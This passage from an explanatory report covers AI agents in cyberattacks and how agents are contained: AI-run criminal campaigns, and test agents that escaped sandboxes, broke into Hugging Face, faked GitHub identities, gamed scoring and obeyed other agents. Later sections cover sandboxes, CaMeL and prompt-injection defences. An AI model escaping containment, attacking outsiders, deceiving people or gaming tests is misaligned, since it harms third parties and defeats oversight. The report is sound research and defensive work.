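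These figures show that the thefts were fast and large, but not how much AI helped, because nobody can observe what the same criminals would have managed without it. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. The evidence that AI helped is stronger for people who could not normally run such operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, and a lone activist who targeted European political parties.

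In another case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. The group's software agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product began to recognise it. Each new detection used to slow attackers down, but Anthropic warns that they may now be able to replace a detected program faster than defenders can learn to recognise the new one.

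People still chose the targets in these operations and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic says AI carried out or coordinated the attack, rather than just giving advice, in most of the operations it describes. But it selected these cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they do not show how common such attacks are.

### An agent that ran on other people's models

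Anthropic could stop these groups by closing the accounts they used to access its models. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught an agent designed to avoid being cut off this way. The agent looked for AI models that their owners had left open to anyone on the internet and used them to plan attacks, so the owners paid for the computing and no provider could ban the attackers (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

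Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a vulnerable system and records what attackers do to it. This one posed as an unprotected AI model. The agent's operators mistook it for a real one and sent it their complete instructions, which were to find and infect new targets, steal databases and logins, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, which the operators called "Skynet" mode, after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

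Of all the agents described here, this one had the clearest instructions to choose its own victims. However, the honeypot did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec did not see how well a real model would have followed them or how many of the 100,000 steps it would have completed. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that none of the techniques was new. Symantec was concerned that combining them in one agent would let less skilled criminals run a broad campaign.

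The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find exposed models, use stolen access keys or read private settings, rather than attacks by this agent. They show that many people, or their programs, are looking for AI models to misuse.

### Google's first case without a human in the loop

Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response unit, found a server that attackers had accidentally left open, and described it in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026). The server held both the attackers' tools and data stolen from victims. One tool used several agents to turn newly released security patches into working attacks and launch them without waiting for a person.

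*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the stolen data suggested the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the system's files were in Russian, and one called the system a "pilot". Google did not name a group or a state. The use of Russian is weak evidence of who wrote the comments, since anyone could have written them in that language.

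Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, quotes Google as saying that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers finding a flaw and using it to get in. This claim is narrower than Otto's own description of an attack run by AI from end to end. A person may have chosen the French websites and decided what to steal. The server also held scripts for later stages of a break-in, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person ran them.

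Even the narrower claim was a change from earlier in the year. In April, Google's Sandra Joyce said that fully agentic mass attacks were not yet widely observed (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In September, Google described a criminal who used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to steal logins on a large scale in under six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). A person had set up that attack, and Google said at the time that it had not seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets. That changed within two months, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

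The system targeted flaws that already had patches, so an organisation that installed each patch immediately would have been much safer. Few organisations are that quick. Verizon puts the median time for a complete fix at 43 days, which leaves plenty of time for an attack that needs no human labour.

Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of one set of patches in October, and that most of them did not work and were probably written by AI. Google says that automated attack systems currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. It expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

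### The FBI's warnings

The FBI, which sells neither AI models nor security products, has reached similar conclusions. Its alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), covers ARTEX, a free system of agents that a developer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents then need little human input. Criminals and other attackers were using ARTEX by August. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

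The alert also needed correcting. In its first version, the FBI wrote that an attack on customers of a cloud backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. The version that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced six days later mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those systems.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is its term for the AI used in these attacks. The FBI says that largely automated campaigns have targeted government, law enforcement and other critical organisations around the world since at least October. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news coverage of the warning, people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had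 been.

The FBI is not a completely separate source either, because its November alert cites research by security companies (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Its December warning also draws on reports from victims and the bureau's own investigations, so it is better evidence that these attacks are happening outside the companies' case studies.

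ARTEX weakens one of the main reasons for doubting that agents had changed ordinary crime, which was that Hughes and colleagues had found no breakthrough tools on criminal forums by mid-2026. The program appeared in July and now has a commercial version. Its developer denied responsibility for the attacks and withdrew it on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

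### Evidence from companies with something to sell

Anthropic has reasons to make its model look capable and its monitoring look effective. It ended its account of the espionage campaign by arguing that the abilities Claude showed in the attacks also make it "crucial for cyber defense", and urging security teams to try AI. Google clearly has an interest too, since *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the November findings, also promotes a defence product built on the company's Gemini models. Symantec sells protection against the kind of attack its honeypot recorded.

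The incentive is more likely to affect which cases the companies publish and how they describe them than to make them invent cases. "The first attack without a human in the loop" attracts far more attention than "a faster version of a known attack, on targets that a person probably chose", though both could describe the same event. Specific evidence, such as captured instructions or stolen data on a server, therefore deserves more trust than a company's overall label or an unexplained percentage.

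The companies also miss attacks. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Google relies on Mandiant's work for victims, its tracking of known attackers and the monitoring of its own platforms, according to Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026). None of the companies may notice a careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, and the victim may not be able to tell that an agent was involved. So the published cases may overstate the autonomy of agents and still undercount how often attackers use them.

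### Has an AI agent spread by itself outside a laboratory?

None of the attacks described here is a confirmed case. In the espionage campaign, the attackers' own software started the copies of Claude, which ran on Anthropic's service. According to published descriptions, Symantec's agent infects machines with mining software, not with copies of itself, and it had no chance to do so in the honeypot. ARTEX has spread widely because people chose to download it.

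That does not prove that no such agent exists. A worm as fast as Slammer would be almost impossible to miss, but a slow one, like those built in laboratories, might infect many machines before anyone realised that the separate break-ins had the same cause.

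## Have agents attacked outsiders without being told to?

A person who wanted to do harm was behind each of those attacks. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents taking security tests had attacked real companies and people. The agents were told to break into simulated targets, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the tests.

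### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they escaped from it.

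A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' records and counted about 1,200 agents sharing messages and about 700 joining the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

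According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private collections of code and some internal data, and obtained logins for other systems, including the company's messaging platform. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the intruder had tampered with the company's public models and data. The company still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

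OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training, against the rules | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 26 June – 4 July | Took control of an internal OpenAI service and overloaded it | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym on 27 June but saw no need to stop the test |
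| 5–7 July | Lost their access | OpenAI found the takeover, made repairs and restarted its security tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to some of those systems | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
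| 20 July | Lost their accounts as OpenAI removed them | The two companies compared evidence and found that it matched |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in first. OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until a week after the break-in ended, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. On 17 July, after the announcement but before this discovery, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the unknown intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI itself.

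When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. Most of what is known about the delay comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their review, but their agreement with the company limited it to the agents' behaviour, so it did not cover whether the safeguards or the response were adequate.

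Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safety filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later spread between simulated devices in Anthropic's experiment, and finished the analysis in hours. The company says this would usually take days.

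### False identities on GitHub

In its test, AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

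In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used these false identities to press one maintainer to approve the code.

The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent's reply, "I don't think your warning is fair". The agent then tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered coming back under another name. It also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them or their AI programming tools to run harmful code. One person grew suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment.

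AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, about three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no lasting harm to anyone outside the test. But it warns that in several cases only an alert person prevented harm, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere, because every run used a version of the same kind of exercise and the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge,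 and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that the model had used a login that another company's agent had left exposed, and had placed attack code on the public internet, where it apparently reached nobody.

### Other tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three cases occurred in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

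In one exercise, the made-up target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company unconnected to the exercise, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's systems. In the third, a research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

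The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched far more widely and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in its own tests with Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target.

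### Were the agents only trying to pass a test?

Both companies describe the attacks as side effects of a model trying to complete its task. OpenAI called its models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and its later findings largely support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

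Most of the agents had already cheated to get the hidden answer they needed, but they mistakenly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so that the cheating would succeed. Some agents kept attacking for days after they had the answer, but this did not improve their scores.

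Hugging Face's investigators saw little sign that the agents aimed to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It sent destructive commands to a cloud service only as trial runs that would change nothing. This is good evidence against vandalism but weaker evidence against theft, since a thief also has reasons to avoid damage. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI, not its agents.

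OpenAI found that some of the agents also stopped working out how to complete their own tasks and began collecting logins and access that might be useful to the group. They had started out pursuing a test score, and OpenAI had never set them this new goal. Anthropic reports that in its own incidents, each agent worked alone and never pursued anything beyond its exercise.

Some agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out its next step. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. Another stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued when a fellow agent told it to, although that agent had no authority to approve anything. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Agents in much the same position behaved so differently that the pressure of a hard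 test can't fully explain the attack.

The cases also differ in how much the agents deceived people. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident mostly tried to fool the automatic scoring, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test repeatedly tried to deceive people over a long period. AISI attributes this to the task too, because nobody had told the agent to lie and it lied to try to retrieve the data. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also considers the behaviour severe.

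### Did they know their targets were real?

In August AISI warned against reading too much into what its agents had done. It had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, so the agents wrongly believed they couldn't be solved within the rules. It also hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed which simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone, but gave no such rules for the internet. AISI also couldn't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed everything was part of the exercise.

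The faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Investigating what the agents believed took longer.

Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. Early in its run, the Mythos 5 agent that published the harmful package reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the whole environment was staged.

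In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the earlier events. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also restarted the original run from various points, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

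Anthropic calls these two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The first is a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and the second is a willingness to risk harm to finish it. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it did not have permission. The research model that stopped of its own accord may have done so by chance, since it usually carried on when the researchers reran the same situation.

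AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions about the GitHub case after recreating the test as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case.

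These experiments can't fully show how a model would treat real people, because researchers have to use simulated targets and the model may correctly conclude that they are simulated. In Anthropic's recreation of the package case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company. However, Mythos 5 wrote the same thing in July about an environment that was real.

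The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case. The agents sought out a real company because they thought it held something they wanted, and at least some of them described it in their reasoning as an outside party.

### Does an attack need a malicious attacker?

Suppose a landlord hires a locksmith to test the lock on one flat. The locksmith can't open it, so he breaks into the flat next door, where he thinks there may be a spare key. He has nothing against the neighbour and takes care not to damage the furniture, but the neighbour still comes home to a broken door and missing papers, and has to change the locks before finding out who did it or why.

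For at least four days, Hugging Face did not know whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign government or somebody's experiment. It reported the intrusion to the police and replaced its credentials, as it would have done after a deliberate attack. The stolen logins would have been just as unsafe to leave in use if it had known that the agents were looking for test answers. The security company that installed Mythos 5's package had even less connection with the exercise, since the agent had no information that the company existed.

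These agents were malicious under a definition based on harm, which is the more useful one for defence. There is little evidence that any of them were malicious in the sense of wanting to hurt someone. They were self-interested agents, since they harmed others in pursuit of a goal. They were not hostile, because OpenAI and AISI did not want the attacks. No outsider had hijacked them either, although the agent that accepted another agent's permission to continue shows how easily an outsider might hijack one.

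The lack of intent does affect what happens after the emergency. OpenAI and Hugging Face shared evidence and worked on the repairs together, which a victim can't expect from a criminal gang. The lack of intent also means that the cause may lie in how a company trains and tests its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations to improve its results. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. OpenAI found that its research model had also cheated more as training went on, and that some of the cheating had earned rewards, though neither company had set out to teach its models to attack anyone.

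All the disclosed cases come from tests in which people told a model to hack something and switched off some of its safeguards. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated its test with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their test environments since July. But Anthropic gives some outside partners access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to become as capable soon. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the protective instructions and filters.

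## Can sandboxes and limited permissions contain an agent?

The owner of a computer can limit what an agent running on it can reach, whether or not the agent has protective instructions and filters. Programmers developed many of the methods for doing this in the 1990s, when web browsers began to run programs written by strangers.

### The Java sandbox

Sun Microsystems released the Java programming language in 1995. Small Java programs called applets could run inside a web page, so opening the page was enough to run a stranger's code. According to Sun's *Java Security Architecture*, programs already on the computer could originally use all its resources, while an applet from the network had to stay in a sandbox. An applet could draw a moving chart, for example, but could not open the user's files.

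Java enforced the rule in several ways. The language stopped a program from reading past the end of its own data, and a verifier checked downloaded code before it ran. A component called the Security Manager then examined each request to use a file or the network and refused those from applets.

The sandbox was also very restrictive. Applets could not save files, for example, so they were of little use as word processors. *Beyond the Sandbox*, a chapter of Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's *Securing Java* (1999), reports that developers complained about the restrictions.

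### What a signature proves

Sun's next version let programmers sign their applets. To sign a program, its author uses a secret key to compute a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. The check shows that the holder of the secret key signed the program and that nobody has changed it since. If the user's computer trusted the key, the applet could do anything that a program installed there could.

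A signature check does not cover what the program does. An honest programmer can sign a program with a dangerous mistake in it, and a criminal can sign malware with a stolen key. ActiveX, Microsoft's rival to Java applets, relied on signatures to help users decide whether to trust a program completely or not run it at all. *Securing Java* describes this approach as suitable only for completely trusted code. Signatures on add-ons for AI agents have the same weakness, because an add-on containing a planted instruction can still have a valid signature.

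### Permissions that few people set

Sun replaced the all-or-nothing choice in 1998. *Going Beyond the Sandbox*, by Gong, Mueller and colleagues, describes a design that let the user or administrator give each program its own permissions. For instance, a company could allow an applet signed by its system administrator to use one particular database and nothing else. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

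Few programmers used the system. *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, explains why. The Security Manager blocked anything that didn't have its own permission. A developer who wanted to limit a program to reading files from one folder therefore also had to find and list every other permission the program and its libraries needed, such as permission to write files. Many developers gave up and granted every permission. Some permissions were also harmless separately but dangerous in combination, and the constant checks slowed programs down.

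OpenJDK decided to phase out the Security Manager, and in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, Reinhold (2024) proposed disabling it permanently. The project now recommends using mechanisms outside the program to isolate all of it instead.

### Programs that carry a proof

A different approach lets a host computer accept code without trusting its author or watching it run. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called it proof-carrying code. The host's owner publishes a safety rule, the programmer sends the program with a mathematical proof that it obeys the rule, and the host checks the proof before running the program.

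They tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and determine whether to pass it to an application. These filters run in the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the computer or expose someone else's data.

In a simplified version of one of their filters, the safety rule is that the filter may read only bytes inside the packet. The operating system guarantees that the packet has n bytes, numbered 0 to n − 1, and that n is at least 64. The filter must read a value whose position depends on k, a number from 0 to 15 stored in the packet.

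1. Read byte 14 and take k from it.
2. Calculate the position p = 4k + 16.
3. If p is n or more, reject the packet and stop.
4. Read byte p.

The proof must show that both reads stay inside the packet. Byte 14 is always inside because n is at least 64. Byte p is inside because p is never below 16 and the filter reaches step 4 only if p is less than n. This holds for every possible packet, so the host does not need to check each one as it arrives.

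Suppose the programmer leaves out step 3 to make the filter faster. If k is 12, then p is 64, but the last byte of a 64-byte packet is number 63. The filter can break the rule, so no valid proof exists. Attaching the old proof doesn't help, because the host derives what the proof must show from the code, and the code has changed.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is difficult. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of code and took one to three milliseconds per filter. The filter then ran at full speed, about ten times as fast as equivalent filters that the operating system interpreted and checked as they ran.

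*Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (1998) later extended the idea to visiting agents. But the two researchers had already named the difficulty of generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. A proof also covers only what the rule states, so a program proven never to read outside its own memory can still send spam. A programmer could try to prove that an AI agent's harness never makes a payment without the owner's approval. It is much harder even to write a formal rule that the model must not fall for a lie.

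### Virtual machines and outgoing connections

Most sandboxes for AI agents work from outside the program they confine, as OpenJDK recommends for Java. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer. An agent can take full control of it and still have no access to the real computer, unless it finds a flaw in the software that separates the two. A container is a lighter alternative that shares the real computer's operating system, so a flaw in that system can let an agent out.

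Isolation also has to cover the network, since an agent with an internet connection can send out stolen data or attack other people. Administrators can limit connections to a list of approved destinations, but an agent might escape through any of them. OpenAI found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages.

Least privilege applies to an agent's credentials too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The agent that books a flight to Rome may hold an airline login that can also cancel all its owner's other trips. A login that can only make bookings, and a payment card with a €150 limit, would reduce the damage a mistake or a thief could do.

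### A rule of two

Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent harm if the permissions it needs for its job are enough to do harm. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, search its owner's inbox and send replies. A stranger could send a message that tricks it into forwarding private emails, which requires only those permissions. A sandbox stopped AgentWorm in tests, but this assistant could forward the emails without leaving its sandbox.

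Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes and outside communication |
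|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Searches the web | Has the user's personal details | Needs approval to book or pay, and can open only links from trusted sources |
| Web researcher | Reads any page | Runs in a sandbox without the user's logins | Can fill in forms and contact any site |
| Company programming agent | Reads only material from approved authors | Can use some live company systems | Can change those systems |

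An agent can sometimes switch between these arrangements. For example, it could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens company files.

The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent, and it does not require anyone to recognise an attack. Meta warns that the rule is not a complete defence, since a person may approve a harmful action without reading the warning. It also protects mainly the agent's user. A hijacked web-research agent has no private data to leak, but it could still send spam or attack another site.

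### How CaMeL separates plans from data

The Rule of Two takes away one of an agent's three abilities or puts a person in charge of it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a system called CaMeL that lets an agent keep all three under tighter control. CaMeL is meant to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions even if the text fools a model.

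*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL's design with an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
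2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email, which a stranger may have written.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the user's policy. It might send the message to a known address without asking but require approval for an unknown one.

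If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may try to follow it, but it cannot forward anything, and the program contains no such step. The hidden text could still make the second model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the two models had this weakness. CaMeL adds the labels and policies, which would make the interpreter stop and ask the user about the unfamiliar address.

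Willison argues that CaMeL's approach is better than training another model to spot attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks is not good enough, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. However, someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, as developers did for Java's permissions. Users who see too many approval requests may also start accepting them all.

### The cost in lost usefulness

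Later tests confirm that CaMeL blocks nearly all standard attacks but show that it can make an agent much less useful. Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving simulated email, workplace chat, banking and travel. Researchers run the tasks normally, then again with hostile instructions planted in the data.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the same models with no defence. But the models completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, down from 59.4% without it. CaMeL also increased the tokens used per task from about 28,000 to 94,000. The small models often wrote programs that would not run, and one did so 68% of the time.

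In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Strict policies were another cause of failure in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), where CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on, because the rules made many of them impossible. For instance, a policy against sending private data to strangers also stops a user from sending some to a new accountant, unless the system lets the user approve it.

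These three papers all promote rival systems, which gave their authors a reason to emphasise CaMeL's weaknesses. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which builds on CaMeL, also found a loss when it tested groups of agents on professional tasks with five models. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models therefore seem to reduce the loss from separating plans from data. They do less to reduce the loss from strict policies, which were switched off in this test.

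Strong models also resist many attacks without CaMeL. In the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-5.5, while 36% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks are fixed. In a large test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model evaluated. An operator who gives up CaMeL to make an agent more useful is therefore relying on the model to resist attacks that nobody has tried yet.

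Xu and colleagues propose a stricter design for small models. It lets an agent send or change something only if the user's request names the recipient, amount or other target exactly, or if the user confirms the action. No attack succeeded in the main test, and the system used less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

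Some useful tasks require an agent to take instructions from what it reads. For example, a user might ask it to install a program by following the instructions on the program's website. The agent cannot plan every step before seeing the page, but if it takes its steps from the page, anyone who alters the page can choose those steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found that most neglected such tasks. A defence can therefore score well by ignoring information that a real agent would need. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. *AgentDyn* (2026) found a similar problem with tasks in changing environments. SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4%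 on AgentDyn. The share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9%.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another difficult case, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for many situations, such as whether a cookie notice appears. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted text could not add new actions, but misleading content on the screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch and open a malicious site.

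CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL but no policies. One agent's output became part of another's instructions, and the second agent treated all of those instructions as coming from its user. An instruction planted in a database then led the last agent to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. No attack succeeded against this version, and the change lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average.

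### Changes after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI has redesigned its research systems on the assumption that an agent may break through any single barrier. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider system. They can no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a restricted service that stores copies of web pages. The company is also isolating or replacing shared services that agents could use to escape, and building tools to stop a group of tests at once.

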